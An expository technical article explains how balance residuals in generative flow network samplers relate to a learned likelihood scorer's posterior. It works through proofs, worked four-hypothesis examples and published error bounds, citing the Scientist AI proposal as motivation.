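# Consistency checks between a hypothesis sampler and a learned likelihood estimator

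## The sampler, the scorer and the posterior they are meant to match

Some automated inference systems split the work of explaining data between a hypothesis sampler and a likelihood estimator. The sampler generates hypotheses, which are candidate explanations of the data. The likelihood estimator, or scorer, estimates how probable the data would be if a given hypothesis were true. Both are usually trained neural networks, and both can be wrong. When the sampler is a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which builds a hypothesis piece by piece, theory specifies how its probabilities must relate to the scorer's output. A consistency check measures how far the two networks depart from that relation. What the check can establish depends on what the networks should compute, which is a question about Bayesian probability.

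### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before the data come in. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data on the assumption that the hypothesis is true. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives every hypothesis a score, and dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis in light of the data:

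posterior(h) = prior(h) × likelihood(h) / Z, where Z is the sum of prior × likelihood over all hypotheses.

Suppose there are just four hypotheses, A, B, C and D, with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. (Only the ratios matter.) Then Z = 10, and the posterior probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

A system that forms theories about the world has far more than four candidates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. Its prior falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write a theory in some chosen language, so if two theories fit the data equally well, the shorter one is exponentially more probable. The paper sets no limit on length, to keep the family of theories expressive enough, which makes it impossible to list them all. There are about 10^30 different strings of just 100 bits, which is roughly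 a dozen characters of plain text. Computing the score of one theory may be easy, but converting it into a probability requires Z, which is a sum over all the theories.

### Sampling in place of listing

If a sampler produces each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability, a user doesn't need the list and can treat a few hundred draws as a representative sample. To answer a question such as whether an action would cause harm, the user can then average over the hypotheses that remain plausible instead of relying on only one.

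The traditional way to sample from the posterior is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk over hypotheses that needs only ratios of scores, in which the normalizing constant Z cancels. The walk must take many steps before the distribution of hypotheses it visits resembles the posterior. It may also take very long to move between modes, which are groups of similar hypotheses that together hold substantial posterior probability. When the data change, a new walk is needed.

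Amortized inference shifts computation to an initial training phase, in which a network is trained once so that it can then perform each inference directly. For instance, Srivastava, Hazra and Dubbaku (2026), in *Variational objectives for amortized Bayesian inference in inverse problems*, train a network that takes measurements of a physical system and returns a posterior over the system's unknown parameters in a single pass.

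*GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that training would be as intractable as MCMC if the modes had no structure in common, because the learner could not then use the modes it had already visited to guess where others were. According to the Scientist AI proposal by Bengio and colleagues, researchers had by 2025 tried these methods only on short, domain-specific theories that a network much smaller than the leading AI models could generate.

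### How a generative flow network builds a hypothesis

Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) introduced the GFlowNet in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, with molecule design in mind. The network starts from an empty object and adds a part at each step until the object is complete. Training aims to make the probability of each finished object proportional to its reward R, a positive number. If the reward is prior times likelihood, the GFlowNet is trained to sample from the posterior.

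We can picture the construction of a hypothesis as water flowing through pipes. Ten litres a minute enter at the top and leave through four outlets at the bottom, one for each of the hypotheses A, B, C and D. The outlets should discharge 4, 3, 2 and 1 litres a minute respectively, in line with the rewards. Between top and bottom are a left and a right junction. The first step of construction chooses a junction, and the second chooses A or B from the left, or C or D from the right. Since nothing leaks, the left junction must carry 7 litres a minute and the right junction 3.

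Each junction is a state, a partly built hypothesis, and the amount of water passing through it is its state flow. The flow at the top is the total Z, here 10. A drop goes left with probability 7/10 and from there to A with probability 4/7, so it reaches A with the intended probability of 4/10. It goes right with probability 3/10 and from there to C with probability 2/3, so it reaches C with probability 2/10. The forward policy is the rule that gives the probability of each branch at every junction. Drawing a hypothesis from the sampler means releasing one drop and seeing where it comes out.

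The sum in this example is just 4 + 3. In a large space, the sum beneath a junction has too many terms to compute, and the reward is available only when an object is complete, so the network has to learn its flows from the hypotheses it has finished during training. Until it has learned them, more water enters some junctions than leaves, and more leaves others than enters. The balance conditions are equations that rule out these mismatches, and a residual measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far one of the equations is from holding.

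Given a state in the same network, the backward policy assigns a probability to each state that could have come immediately before it. Each of the four hypotheses has only one possible predecessor, which therefore has probability 1. A, for example, can only have come from "left". The policy can divide the probability among several predecessors when different building orders lead to the same object, as when a molecule is built atom by atom. The tutorial *Generative Flow Networks for ML Researchers* describes the backward policy as the rule that splits an object's weight among the paths leading to it.

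The choice of backward policy changes the flows inside the network but not the target distribution at the outlets. Suppose B in the example can be reached from "right" as well as from "left", and the backward policy assigns half of B's reward to each route. The left junction now carries 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 litres and the right junction carries 1.5 + 2 + 1 = 4.5. A drop reaches B by each route with probability 1.5/10, or 0.3 in total. If the policy instead assigned 2 litres to the left route and 1 to the right, the junctions would carry 6 and 4, and the probability of reaching B would still be 0.3.

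Ignoring the second route biases the sampling. Bengio and colleagues prove in the original GFlowNet paper that a method that treats such a network as a tree samples each object in proportion to its reward times the number of paths leading to it. B would then make up 6/13 of the samples, about 46 percent, instead of the correct 30 percent. For molecules, the distortion can grow exponentially with size, because large molecules can be built in many more orders than small ones.

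In symbols, with F for flow, s for a state and s′ for a state one step further on, the definitions that Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, use are:

- forward policy: P_F(s′ | s) = F(s → s′) / F(s), the share of the water at s that goes on to s′;
- backward policy: P_B(s | s′) = F(s → s′) / F(s′), the share of the water at s′ that came from s.

When the flow network is balanced, the flow equals Z at the initial state and R(x) at each terminal state x, so the sampler produces x with probability R(x)/Z.

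### Sampler, scorer, posterior and facts

The numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the picture of the pipes could come from any source, but in practice such numbers come from a model. Even the first GFlowNet paper used a stand-in reward, a network fitted to the results of laboratory assays, which the researchers would retrain whenever new results arrived. In the two-part systems discussed here, the reward is the prior times the scorer's estimate of the likelihood. Training pushes the sampler towards the scorer's posterior, the distribution proportional to that product.

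The true posterior uses the exact likelihoods instead. The two posteriors match if the scorer is right up to a constant factor. A scorer that doubled every likelihood would raise Z from 10 to 20 and leave all four probabilities unchanged. Errors that vary between hypotheses do change the probabilities. Suppose the scorer overestimates the likelihood of A by a factor of four and underestimates that of D by the same factor, so the exact scores are 1, 3, 2 and 4. Suppose also that the sampler has learned nothing yet and picks all four hypotheses equally often.

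| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler's distribution (untrained) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Scorer's posterior | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| True posterior | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

One of the four hypotheses may be true, or none of them. If C is true, the true posterior still correctly gives it only 0.2, because the data were scarce or happened to favour other hypotheses. More data tends to close this gap. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) cites the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, by which the posterior concentrates around the truth as data accumulate, under suitable conditions. But this requires a prior that gives the neighbourhood of the truth some probability. If the right explanation is a fifth hypothesis missing from the list, no amount of data will give it any posterior probability.

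### Splitting the error in two

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two of these distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each hypothesis, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The differences between the untrained sampler and the scorer's posterior are 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15, so the distance is 0.2. The event "A or B" has the same difference, since its probability is 0.5 under one and 0.7 under the other. The distance between the scorer's posterior and the true posterior is 0.3.

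Total variation obeys the triangle inequality: going from one distribution to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. Hence

TV(sampler, posterior) ≤ TV(sampler, scorer's posterior) + TV(scorer's posterior, posterior).

Srivastava and colleagues use the same step, but with the Wasserstein distance, in a system with the same two parts. A learned substitute for a computationally intensive physics simulation supplies the likelihoods, and an inference network returns the posterior. They first fit the substitute until its average relative error falls below 1 percent, then freeze it and train the inference network.

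A balance residual provides information only about the distance between the sampler and the scorer's posterior, because it is computed from the sampler's policies and flows and the reward, without the exact likelihood. The error bounds in the literature are limited in the same way. Hu and colleagues use the training loss to bound the discrepancy between the sampler's distribution and R(x)/Z, whatever R is.

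The inequality gives only an upper limit on the sampler's error, so lowering that limit does not guarantee a smaller error. If the sampler in the example is trained until it matches the scorer's posterior exactly, every residual is zero and the sum on the right of the inequality falls from 0.5 to 0.3. But the actual distance from the sampler to the true posterior rises from 0.2 (the differences are again 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15) to 0.3, because the trained sampler shares the scorer's mistake about A and D and the untrained one did not. The numbers are contrived, and with a good scorer one would expect training to help.

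Sprungk bounds how far the scorer's errors can move the posterior in total variation distance. The bound applies when likelihoods are scaled so that the best-fitting hypothesis has likelihood 1, and the scorer never returns a likelihood above 1 on that scale. It equals the absolute error in the scorer's log-likelihood, averaged over the prior, divided by the true likelihood, also averaged over the prior. With equal priors in the four-hypothesis example, the average true likelihood is 0.625, so an average log-likelihood error of 0.1 can move the posterior by at most 0.16. For the scorer that confuses A with D, the average error is about 0.69 and the bound is 1.1, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

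The division causes trouble for any system with a lot of data. If the data rule out all but one of a thousand equally probable hypotheses, the average likelihood is about 0.001, and an average log-error of 0.1 gives a limit of 100. Sprungk argues that this problem is not just a weakness of the proof. When there are infinitely many hypotheses and each has zero prior probability, one can construct a scorer whose average error is arbitrarily small but whose best-fitting hypothesis is wrong. As the data accumulate, its posterior concentrates around that wrong hypothesis.

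This matters for AI designs like the one Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe in *The Scientist AI*. That design lets a generator produce even misleading arguments, on the grounds that a neutral probability estimator will evaluate them. If the generator is a GFlowNet, the designers can use balance residuals to check whether it samples in proportion to the estimator's scores, but they need other evidence that the scores are right.

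## What a zero residual proves

If a balance condition holds exactly everywhere in the network, the sampler provably produces each hypothesis x with its posterior probability, R(x)/Z. That probability depends on the scores of all the other hypotheses through the total Z, but a program can evaluate the balance condition without knowing the true Z. The condition is local and compares flows at one state, across one building step or along one path.

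### Three forms of the balance condition

Bengio and colleagues introduced flow matching in the original GFlowNet paper. The network outputs a flow for every pipe, and training pushes each junction s′ to pass on as much as it receives:

sum of F(s → s′) over all predecessors s = sum of F(s′ → s″) over all successors s″

At a finished hypothesis x, the reward R(x) replaces the sum on the right. In the example with four hypotheses, the left junction receives 7 litres and passes on 4 and 3 litres. To evaluate the condition, a program must list every state that could come just before or just after s′.

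In *GFlowNet Foundations*, Bengio and colleagues avoided these sums with detailed balance, which compares two descriptions of a single building step:

F(s) × P_F(s′ | s) = F(s′) × P_B(s | s′), with F(x) = R(x) for every finished x

Each side is the flow from s to s′, calculated with the forward policy on the left and the backward policy on the right. For the step from the left junction to A, the equation is 7 × 4/7 = 4 × 1.

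Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, a paper that many others cite as Malkin and colleagues, dispensed with the flows at intermediate states as well. Their condition concerns a whole path τ from the empty object to a finished hypothesis x:

Z × P_F(τ) = R(x) × P_B(τ | x)

Here P_F(τ) is the product of the forward probabilities along the path, and P_B(τ | x) is the product of the backward probabilities. The only flow the network still has to learn is Z, a single number. The sampler goes left with probability 0.7 and from there to A with probability 4/7, so the left side is 10 × 0.7 × 4/7 = 4. The right side is R(A) = 4, since each state on this path has only one predecessor.

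In all three cases the residual is the logarithm of the left side divided by the right side, and the usual training loss is its square. Suppose the network has the right total of 10 but still picks each branch with probability 1/2. The path to A then carries 2.5 litres instead of the 4 that would match its reward, so the residual is log(2.5/4) = −0.47 and the loss is 0.22. The path to D carries 2.5 litres instead of 1, so the residual is 0.92 and the loss is 0.84. Other losses reach zero in the same cases. For example, *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (Yu, 2025) analyses a version of flow matching that squares the plain difference between inflow and outflow.

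If they hold everywhere, the three conditions are equally strong. Flow matching yields detailed balance by definition: if we calculate both policies from the pipe flows, each side of the detailed balance equation is just the flow from s to s′. To get from detailed balance to trajectory balance, we multiply the equations for all the steps of a path. For the path to A, this gives

(10 × 0.7) × (7 × 4/7) = (7 × 1) × (4 × 1),

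and the flow of 7 at the left junction cancels, leaving 10 × 0.7 × 4/7 = 4. In the other direction, adding up the detailed balance equations over all predecessors of a state recovers flow matching, because the backward probabilities at that state sum to 1. *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (2025) contains a proof of this last implication for networks in which construction can run in circles.

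The choice between them affects training and diagnosis. With flow matching or detailed balance, a correction at a finished hypothesis moves back towards the start one step at a time. Trajectory balance corrects the whole path at once, although Whitammer and colleagues warn that its gradients can be noisier. On a molecule design task it also ran up to five times faster than flow matching, because it doesn't need the list of predecessors. A large detailed balance residual points to a particular step. The trajectory balance residual is the sum of these residuals along the path, so it can't show which step is at fault.

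### The proof

The other two conditions imply trajectory balance, so we only need to prove the theorem for complete paths. Suppose the residual is zero on every complete path, and let Ẑ be the network's estimate of the total, which might be wrong.

1. The sampler produces x by following one of the paths that end at x, and it follows only one path per draw. Its probability of producing x, p(x), is therefore the sum of P_F(τ) over all those paths.
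2. On each path the residual is zero, so P_F(τ) = (R(x)/Ẑ) × P_B(τ | x).
3. The factor R(x)/Ẑ is the same for every path to x. Taking it out of the sum gives p(x) = (R(x)/Ẑ) × (the sum of P_B(τ | x) over all paths to x).
4. That sum is 1. Imagine taking x apart step by step, drawing each predecessor from the backward policy. Construction never runs in circles, so this process must end at the empty object, and it retraces exactly one path. The probabilities of all the ways back therefore add up to 1.
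5. Hence p(x) = R(x)/Ẑ.
6. The sampler always finishes some hypothesis, so the probabilities p(x) sum to 1. Then Ẑ must equal the sum of all the rewards, which is Z, and p(x) = R(x)/Z.

*GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio et al.) proves step 4 by induction on the length of the longest path. The step matters when a hypothesis can be reached by several routes. For instance, if B can be reached from either junction and the backward policy gives each route probability 1/2, the two probabilities add up to 1.

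Step 6 gives the sum over all hypotheses, which was too long to compute directly. When the reward is prior times likelihood, this sum is the overall probability of the data under the model, which statisticians call the evidence. The network learns the evidence as a by-product, but it is the evidence calculated from the scorer's likelihoods.

A sampler can draw from exactly the right distribution and still have nonzero residuals. If its policies are perfect but Ẑ is 20 instead of 10, the residual on every path is log 2, or 0.69. The same can happen if the forward policy sends 1.5 litres to B along each route, while the backward policy assigns 2 to the left route and 1 to the right. The residuals are then log(1.5/2) = −0.29 and log(1.5/1) = 0.41, but B still makes up the correct 30 percent of draws. A nonzero residual proves that Ẑ, the two policies and the reward are inconsistent, which may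 or may not affect the samples.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training can bring the residuals to zero. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) construct a case in which a common type of neural network for graphs cannot distinguish two building steps, although they lead to hypotheses with rewards of 4 and 8. The network has to give both steps the same probability, so at least one residual stays nonzero, which makes this kind of error detectable.

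### Conditions of the proof

The theorem requires residuals of exactly zero. *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that the usual objectives guarantee correct sampling only when the loss is zero everywhere, which training only approaches in practice. Small nonzero residuals therefore need separate bounds.

The proof also requires the residual to be zero everywhere. Suppose the sampler almost never goes right and estimates the total as 7. It goes left with probability close to 1, then chooses A with probability 4/7 and B with probability 3/7. The condition becomes 7 × 1 × 4/7 = 4 on the path to A and 7 × 1 × 3/7 = 3 on the path to B, so both residuals are zero to many decimal places. A test on paths drawn from the sampler will include only these two and detect no error, although C and D should make up 30 percent of the samples. The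 proof fails at the last step because the estimated total matches the sum of only the rewards the test covered, which is less than Z.

Whitammer and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the training policy has full support, meaning that it gives every path positive probability. If the expected loss under such a policy is exactly zero, the loss must be zero on every path. Policy networks usually satisfy this assumption in theory, since their standard output layer never returns a probability of exactly zero. But the expected loss is an average over all paths, weighted by their probabilities, and a tester has only a finite sample. When hypotheses include real-valued parameters, single paths typically have probability zero, so the condition needs rewording. *A theory of continuous generative flow networks* (2023) requires zero loss "almost surely", which permits exceptions on a set of states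 or steps that has zero weight under the chosen measure.

Rewards and probabilities must be positive mainly because the residual uses their logarithms. If the data rule out a hypothesis, its likelihood and reward are both 0. The balance equation could still hold, with zero on both sides, but a policy network can't return exactly zero, so the log-ratio is infinite. Whitammer and colleagues therefore assume that R is positive, and mention that adding a small constant to the flows can relax this assumption. With the same constant on both sides, a residual of zero still means that the two flows are equal, but the constant can make large relative errors look small. If we add 1 to each side, a flow of 0.001 where the target is 0.002 produces a residual of −0.001 instead of −0.69.

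A zero forward probability is more serious if the hypothesis has a positive reward. The residual on its path is then minus infinity, but the sampler never generates that path, so an on-policy test can't detect the residual.

The backward probabilities at each state must also sum to 1 over all its actual predecessors. If a programmer treats the network as a tree and sets every backward probability to 1, forgetting that B has two predecessors, the sum in step 4 counts the paths to each hypothesis. This produces the path-counting bias described in the original GFlowNet paper. All residuals can still be zero, with an estimated total of 4 + 2 × 3 + 2 + 1 = 13, because the condition being checked uses the same wrong probabilities.

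### If the terminal flow is left free

Trajectory balance includes the reward explicitly. Flow matching and detailed balance relate flows inside the network to one another, so the designer has to add the requirement F(x) = R(x) for finished hypotheses. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) links the popularity of trajectory balance to this difference. The continuous theory treats matching the reward as a separate condition with its own loss.

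Suppose a designer forgets the requirement and lets the network output F(x) for finished hypotheses too. Multiplying the detailed balance equations along a path gives F(s₀) × P_F(τ) = F(x) × P_B(τ | x), where s₀ is the empty object. The rest of the proof is unchanged and gives p(x) = F(x)/F(s₀), which does not include the reward. Every residual is zero, but the sampler matches whatever terminal flows the network outputs.

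da Silva and colleagues prove a similar result for two kinds of GFlowNet in which the reward does appear in the equations, so the gap is harder to notice. Both spread the reward over the building steps, which gives the network a training signal before the object is complete. Each step has a number ϕ(s, s′), and the numbers along any path to x add up to −log R(x). In forward-looking GFlowNets, ϕ comes from a hand-made function that rates partly built objects. In LED-GFlowNets (for "learning energy decompositions"), a further network learns it. The network also learns a remaining flow F̃, and the condition for a single step is

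F̃(s) × exp(ϕ(s, s′)) × P_F(s′ | s) = F̃(s′) × P_B(s | s′).

If we multiply these equations along a path, the values of F̃ at intermediate states cancel again. The exponentials multiply to exp(−log R(x)), which is 1/R(x):

F̃(s₀) × P_F(τ) / R(x) = F̃(x) × P_B(τ | x).

Solving for P_F(τ) and summing over all paths to x, with the backward probabilities again adding up to 1, gives

p(x) = R(x) × F̃(x) / F̃(s₀).

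The sampler draws each finished hypothesis x with probability proportional to the reward R(x) times F̃(x), and the equations don't determine F̃(x). In their version of the forward-looking method, Hu and colleagues fix F̃(x) at 1 for every finished hypothesis, which makes the probabilities proportional to R again.

In the example with rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1, if the learned factors are 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, every product of reward and factor is 1, and the sampler picks all four hypotheses equally often. Every residual is now zero, even though the sampler has the same distribution as before training, at a total variation distance of 0.2 from the scorer's posterior. Other factors would produce any other distribution that gives each hypothesis a positive probability, so zero residuals don't rule out any of these distributions. The mistake is easy to make in code, and da Silva and colleagues believe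 that some published experiments contain it.

### Why many backward policies work

The backward policy is also free, and often learned, but it can't absorb errors in the same way. Its probabilities over the paths to x always sum to 1 (step 4 of the proof), so it can shift weight between those paths but, unlike a free terminal flow, can't change the total weight of x.

Any backward policy therefore has a matching solution, which we can build from the bottom up. We start with R(x) litres at each outlet, divide them among the predecessors as the backward policy prescribes, add up what arrives at each junction, and continue upwards until everything has reached the top. This determines every flow, and therefore the forward policy. Whitammer and colleagues point out that each backward policy has only one solution. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) uses this uniqueness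 in a two-stage method, which first learns a backward policy by its own criterion, then freezes it and trains the forward policy with trajectory balance.

Yu describes the freedom with linear algebra. Flow matching is a system of linear equations with one unknown for each pipe and one equation for each state, and most networks have more pipes than states. The example has seven pipes when B has two routes. The two junctions and four outlets give six equations, and the equation at the top follows from the others. Only the flow from the left junction to B is left to choose, and it can be anything from 0 to 3 litres. The original tree had six pipes, six equations and only one solution.

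The number of values left free grows quickly with the size of the problem. Whitammer and colleagues use an 8 by 8 grid on which the sampler starts in one corner, moves right or up, and can stop in any cell. By the same count, even this small problem has 49 free numbers. They show two quite different forward policies that sample from the same reward on this grid. One comes from a backward policy that gives all predecessors equal probability. The other comes from a learned backward policy and tends to make all its moves in one direction before making any in the other.

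Two trained samplers can therefore disagree at nearly every step and both be correct, so comparing their step-by-step probabilities doesn't test either one. In a tree, the flow at a partly built hypothesis equals the combined score of all the complete hypotheses that can be built from it. When some of those hypotheses can also be reached by other routes, the flow depends on the backward policy. For example, when B has two routes, the hypotheses below the left junction have a combined score of 7, but the flow there is 5.5 under one backward policy and 6 under another.

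### Detailed balance in Markov chain Monte Carlo

Bengio and colleagues named their detailed balance condition after the one in MCMC, and the two equations look alike. In MCMC, the condition for a target distribution π and a rule T for moving between hypotheses is

π(x) × T(x → y) = π(y) × T(y → x).

Here x and y are both complete hypotheses, and a single rule T governs moves in both directions. In a GFlowNet, s′ is one step closer to completion than s, and separate policies govern forward and backward moves. The sampler uses only the forward policy, while the backward policy is used for training and checking.

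MCMC methods usually satisfy the condition by construction. In the example, suppose the walk proposes one of the other three hypotheses at random. It always accepts a move to a higher score, and it accepts a move to a lower score with probability equal to the ratio of the scores. The flow from A to B is then 0.4 × 1/3 × 3/4 = 0.1, and the flow from B to A is 0.3 × 1/3 × 1 = 0.1. The condition holds from the first step, and it guarantees that if the current hypothesis has the target distribution, the next one will too. But a walk that starts at A is at A with probability 1 rather than 0.4, and its distribution takes time to approach the target.

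A GFlowNet is trained to satisfy the balance condition, which does not hold at first. Once it holds everywhere, each pass through the network produces an independent sample from exactly the right distribution. Balance residuals are therefore useful for checking a GFlowNet. They cannot show whether an MCMC run has been long enough, because the residuals of a correctly programmed walk are zero however poor its samples are. Users of MCMC need other evidence that the walk has converged.

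### The reward is taken as given

In the proof, R(x) is just a positive number attached to x. The proof requires only that this number be the same for every path to x and that the sum over all hypotheses be finite, regardless of where the number came from. If a fixed table of random positive numbers replaced the exact likelihoods, a sampler with zero residuals would draw hypotheses in proportion to the table's entries. The scorer that confuses A with D also meets these requirements.

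## What a small residual proves

Training leaves small but nonzero residuals, so the exact theorem never strictly applies to a real sampler. Since 2025, several papers have tried to address this by using some measure of the residuals to bound the distance between the sampler's distribution and its target. The target here is the scorer's posterior, π(x) = R(x)/Z. The bounds differ mainly in what a tester must know to use them.

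### One step out of balance

da Silva and colleagues take a perfectly balanced network and disturb it in one place. They pour an extra δ litres into one junction, send all of it to a single successor, and let it run down to the hypotheses below, which form a set D. The total rises from Z to Z + δ, and the distance from the target then satisfies

δ/(Z + δ) × (1 − π(D)) ≤ TV ≤ δ/(Z + δ) × (1 − the smallest π(x) in D)

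Let w(x) be the share of the extra water that ends at x. The sampler's probability for x becomes (R(x) + w(x)δ)/(Z + δ), which differs from π(x) by δ/(Z + δ) × (w(x) − π(x)). The sampler's distance from the target is therefore δ/(Z + δ) times the total variation distance between w and π. Both distances are smallest when the extra water divides in proportion to the rewards in D, and largest when it all ends at the least probable hypothesis in D.

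Suppose one extra litre goes right in the example with rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1. Then δ/(Z + δ) = 1/11, or 0.091, and the set D contains hypotheses C and D, with a combined probability of 0.3. The distance ranges from 0.091 × 0.7 = 0.064, if hypotheses C and D share the litre two to one, to 0.091 × 0.9 = 0.082, if hypothesis D receives all of it.

The same residual can do different amounts of harm in different places. If 4 litres arrive at the right junction and the network still estimates its flow as 3, the residual on that step is log(4/3) = 0.29 and the distance is 0.064. On the last step to hypothesis D, the same residual means only a third of a litre too much, and the distance is 0.029. da Silva and colleagues conclude that errors near the start of construction can do more damage than errors near the end. In their experiments with evolutionary trees and with sets, the early steps also dominated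 the detailed balance loss at the beginning of training. But the harm doesn't always increase with the flow. A residual of 0.29 on the step to the left junction, which carries 70 percent of the flow, gives a distance of 0.057, because an error that affects most hypotheses equally partly cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

Hu and colleagues point out that this theorem describes the effect of one particular disturbance and does not bound the error of a network with an arbitrary loss. A trained network has errors of both signs at nearly every step. The formula also contains the total probability of everything below the faulty step, which da Silva and colleagues acknowledge is infeasible to compute in most realistic problems.

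### A limit on every residual

Lei and colleagues allow errors everywhere, provided that none is large. Suppose the trajectory balance residual lies between −c and c on every complete path. The forward flow Ẑ × P_F(τ) is then within a factor of e^c of the backward flow R(x) × P_B(τ | x). Adding up the flows over all paths gives Ẑ on one side and Z on the other, so Ẑ is at most e^c × Z. It follows that

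P_F(τ) ≥ e^(−c) × R(x) × P_B(τ | x) / Ẑ ≥ e^(−2c) × R(x) × P_B(τ | x) / Z.

Summing over the paths to x, we find that the sampler gives each hypothesis at least e^(−2c) times its correct probability. The two distributions therefore overlap by at least e^(−2c), and since total variation distance is one minus the overlap,

TV ≤ 1 − exp(−2c).

With c = 0.1, the limit is 0.18. The factor of 2 in the exponent allows for an error on the path itself and another in the estimated total.

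This bound is valid but loose. Under the same assumption, the ratio of the sampler's probability to the target probability can vary between hypotheses by a factor of at most e^(2c), and its average under the target must be 1. The distance is therefore greatest when the ratio is e^c for some hypotheses and e^(−c) for the rest. This gives a tighter bound of (e^c − 1)/(e^c + 1), which is 0.05 for c = 0.1. The untrained sampler that picks all four hypotheses equally often has a largest residual of 0.92. Its distance from the target is 0.2, while the tighter bound is 0.43 and the published one is 0.84.

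For detailed balance and flow matching, residuals add up along a path. If no step has a residual larger than c and the longest path has L steps, a path residual can be as large as Lc, and the limit becomes 1 − exp(−2Lc). Long constructions soon make it useless:

| Largest residual on any step | Limit on TV, 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
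| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

These figures assume the worst case, in which all errors on a path have the same sign. If the signs were independent, twenty residuals of 0.1 would typically add up to about 0.45 instead of 2. Yu makes a similar assumption, that errors become less correlated the further apart their steps are, and combines it with others to estimate how many training paths a given accuracy requires. Apart from a logarithmic factor, that number grows in proportion to the number of states times the path length, so it is impractically large when there are 10^30 states. Yu calls the assumptions mild, but one of them is that training visits every state with some minimum probability, and a sampler that has stopped visiting part of the space violates it.

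### A large residual in an accurate sampler

The bounds hold in only one direction, because a nearly perfect sampler can still have an enormous residual. Lei and colleagues show this with a regular tree in which every leaf has reward 1 except one, whose reward is a tiny ε. After a network has learned these rewards exactly, they raise the odd leaf's reward to 1 to simulate the discovery of another mode.

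Suppose a tree has ten levels and three branches at each junction, giving 59,049 leaves, and ε is one millionth. After the change, the sampler is wrong about a single leaf that should have probability 1/59,049, so the sampler's distance from the new target is about 0.000017. But the residual on the path to that leaf is log ε = −13.8, and its square is 191. As ε approaches zero, the distance hardly changes, while the loss on this path grows without limit.

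Lei and colleagues generalize the example to any construction graph. When rewards increase, the distance is at most the increase divided by the new total. But the largest loss depends on the hypothesis whose reward has grown by the largest factor, no matter how small its probability is. This matters in training, where one newly found hypothesis can dominate an update.

It also means that a tester who looks only at the largest residual can reject a good sampler. With c = 13.8, the limit on the distance is almost 1. By contrast, the average loss on the sampler's own paths is only about 0.000000003, because the sampler draws the faulty path about once in 60 billion attempts.

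A repair that Lei and colleagues call reference flow adds the same amount of flow, δ(τ), to both sides of the balance equation on paths with large residuals. The amount is just enough to bring the residual down to c. If Δ is the sum of these additions over all paths, the limit becomes

TV ≤ (1 − exp(−2c)) × (1 + Δ/Z).

In the tree, the faulty path needs an addition of 9.5 to reduce its residual to 0.1. Since Z is 59,049, the second factor is almost exactly 1 and the limit is again 0.18. All the other residuals are zero, so a tester can choose a much smaller c, and the limit then approaches 0.000034, only twice the true distance.

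Adding a fixed constant to every path raises the limit far more. If a million paths each receive 0.001 and Z is 10, then Δ/Z is 100 and the limit for c = 0.1 is 18. Lei and colleagues warn that even a constant no larger than the smallest reward can make a guarantee vacuous. When there are too many paths to sum over, they estimate Δ/Z by averaging over paths drawn from the target, but a tester may not be able to draw such paths.

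### A certificate from sampled paths

No one can check every path in a large space, so Lei and colleagues also derive a certificate from samples. The tester draws n paths from the sampler and m paths from the target. Drawing a path from the target means picking a hypothesis x with probability π(x) and taking it apart with the backward policy. If none of these paths has a residual larger than c in either direction, then with confidence 1 − 2α

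TV ≤ exp(2c) − 1 + log(1/α)/m + log(1/α)/n.

For 95 percent confidence, α is 0.025 and log(1/α) is 3.69. With c = 0.1 and 1,000 paths from each source, the limit is 0.221 + 0.0037 + 0.0037, or about 0.23.

A path is bad if its residual exceeds c. If bad paths made up more than 0.37 percent of the target, 1,000 draws from it would miss them all with probability below 0.025. The same reasoning applies to the sampler's own draws. So if neither set of draws contains a bad path, bad paths can contribute at most 0.0074 to the distance, and the remaining paths at most exp(2c) − 1. These bounds don't depend on the size of the hypothesis space.

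More samples would barely lower the limit here, because 0.221 of it comes from c. Lei and colleagues set a goal of 0.01 at 95 percent confidence. Even with 1,500 paths from each source, reaching that goal requires every sampled residual to be below about 0.0025. Only their simplest task, a regular tree, met the condition for stopping early.

The greater difficulty is that half of the paths must come from the target. The sampler's purpose is to draw from the target, so a tester who could already do this reliably would have little need for it. A long MCMC run could supply the draws, but the tester would need evidence that it had converged.

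The sampler's own paths can't replace draws from the target. The sampler that almost never takes the right-hand branch and estimates the total as 7 passes a test on its own paths. Draws from the target end at C or D 30 percent of the time, so ten of them have a 97 percent chance of exposing the error.

If the tester cannot sample from the target, Lei and colleagues restrict the certificate to a list of known hypotheses. The tester picks hypotheses from the list in proportion to reward, takes them apart, and compares the resulting paths with sampler paths that end on the list. In a task with RNA sequences of length 14, they keep the 10,000 best sequences found so far, out of 268,435,456 possible. The certificate covers only the relative probabilities within the list. It extends approximately to the whole space if the list holds nearly all the reward and the estimated total reward matches the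 list's total reward.

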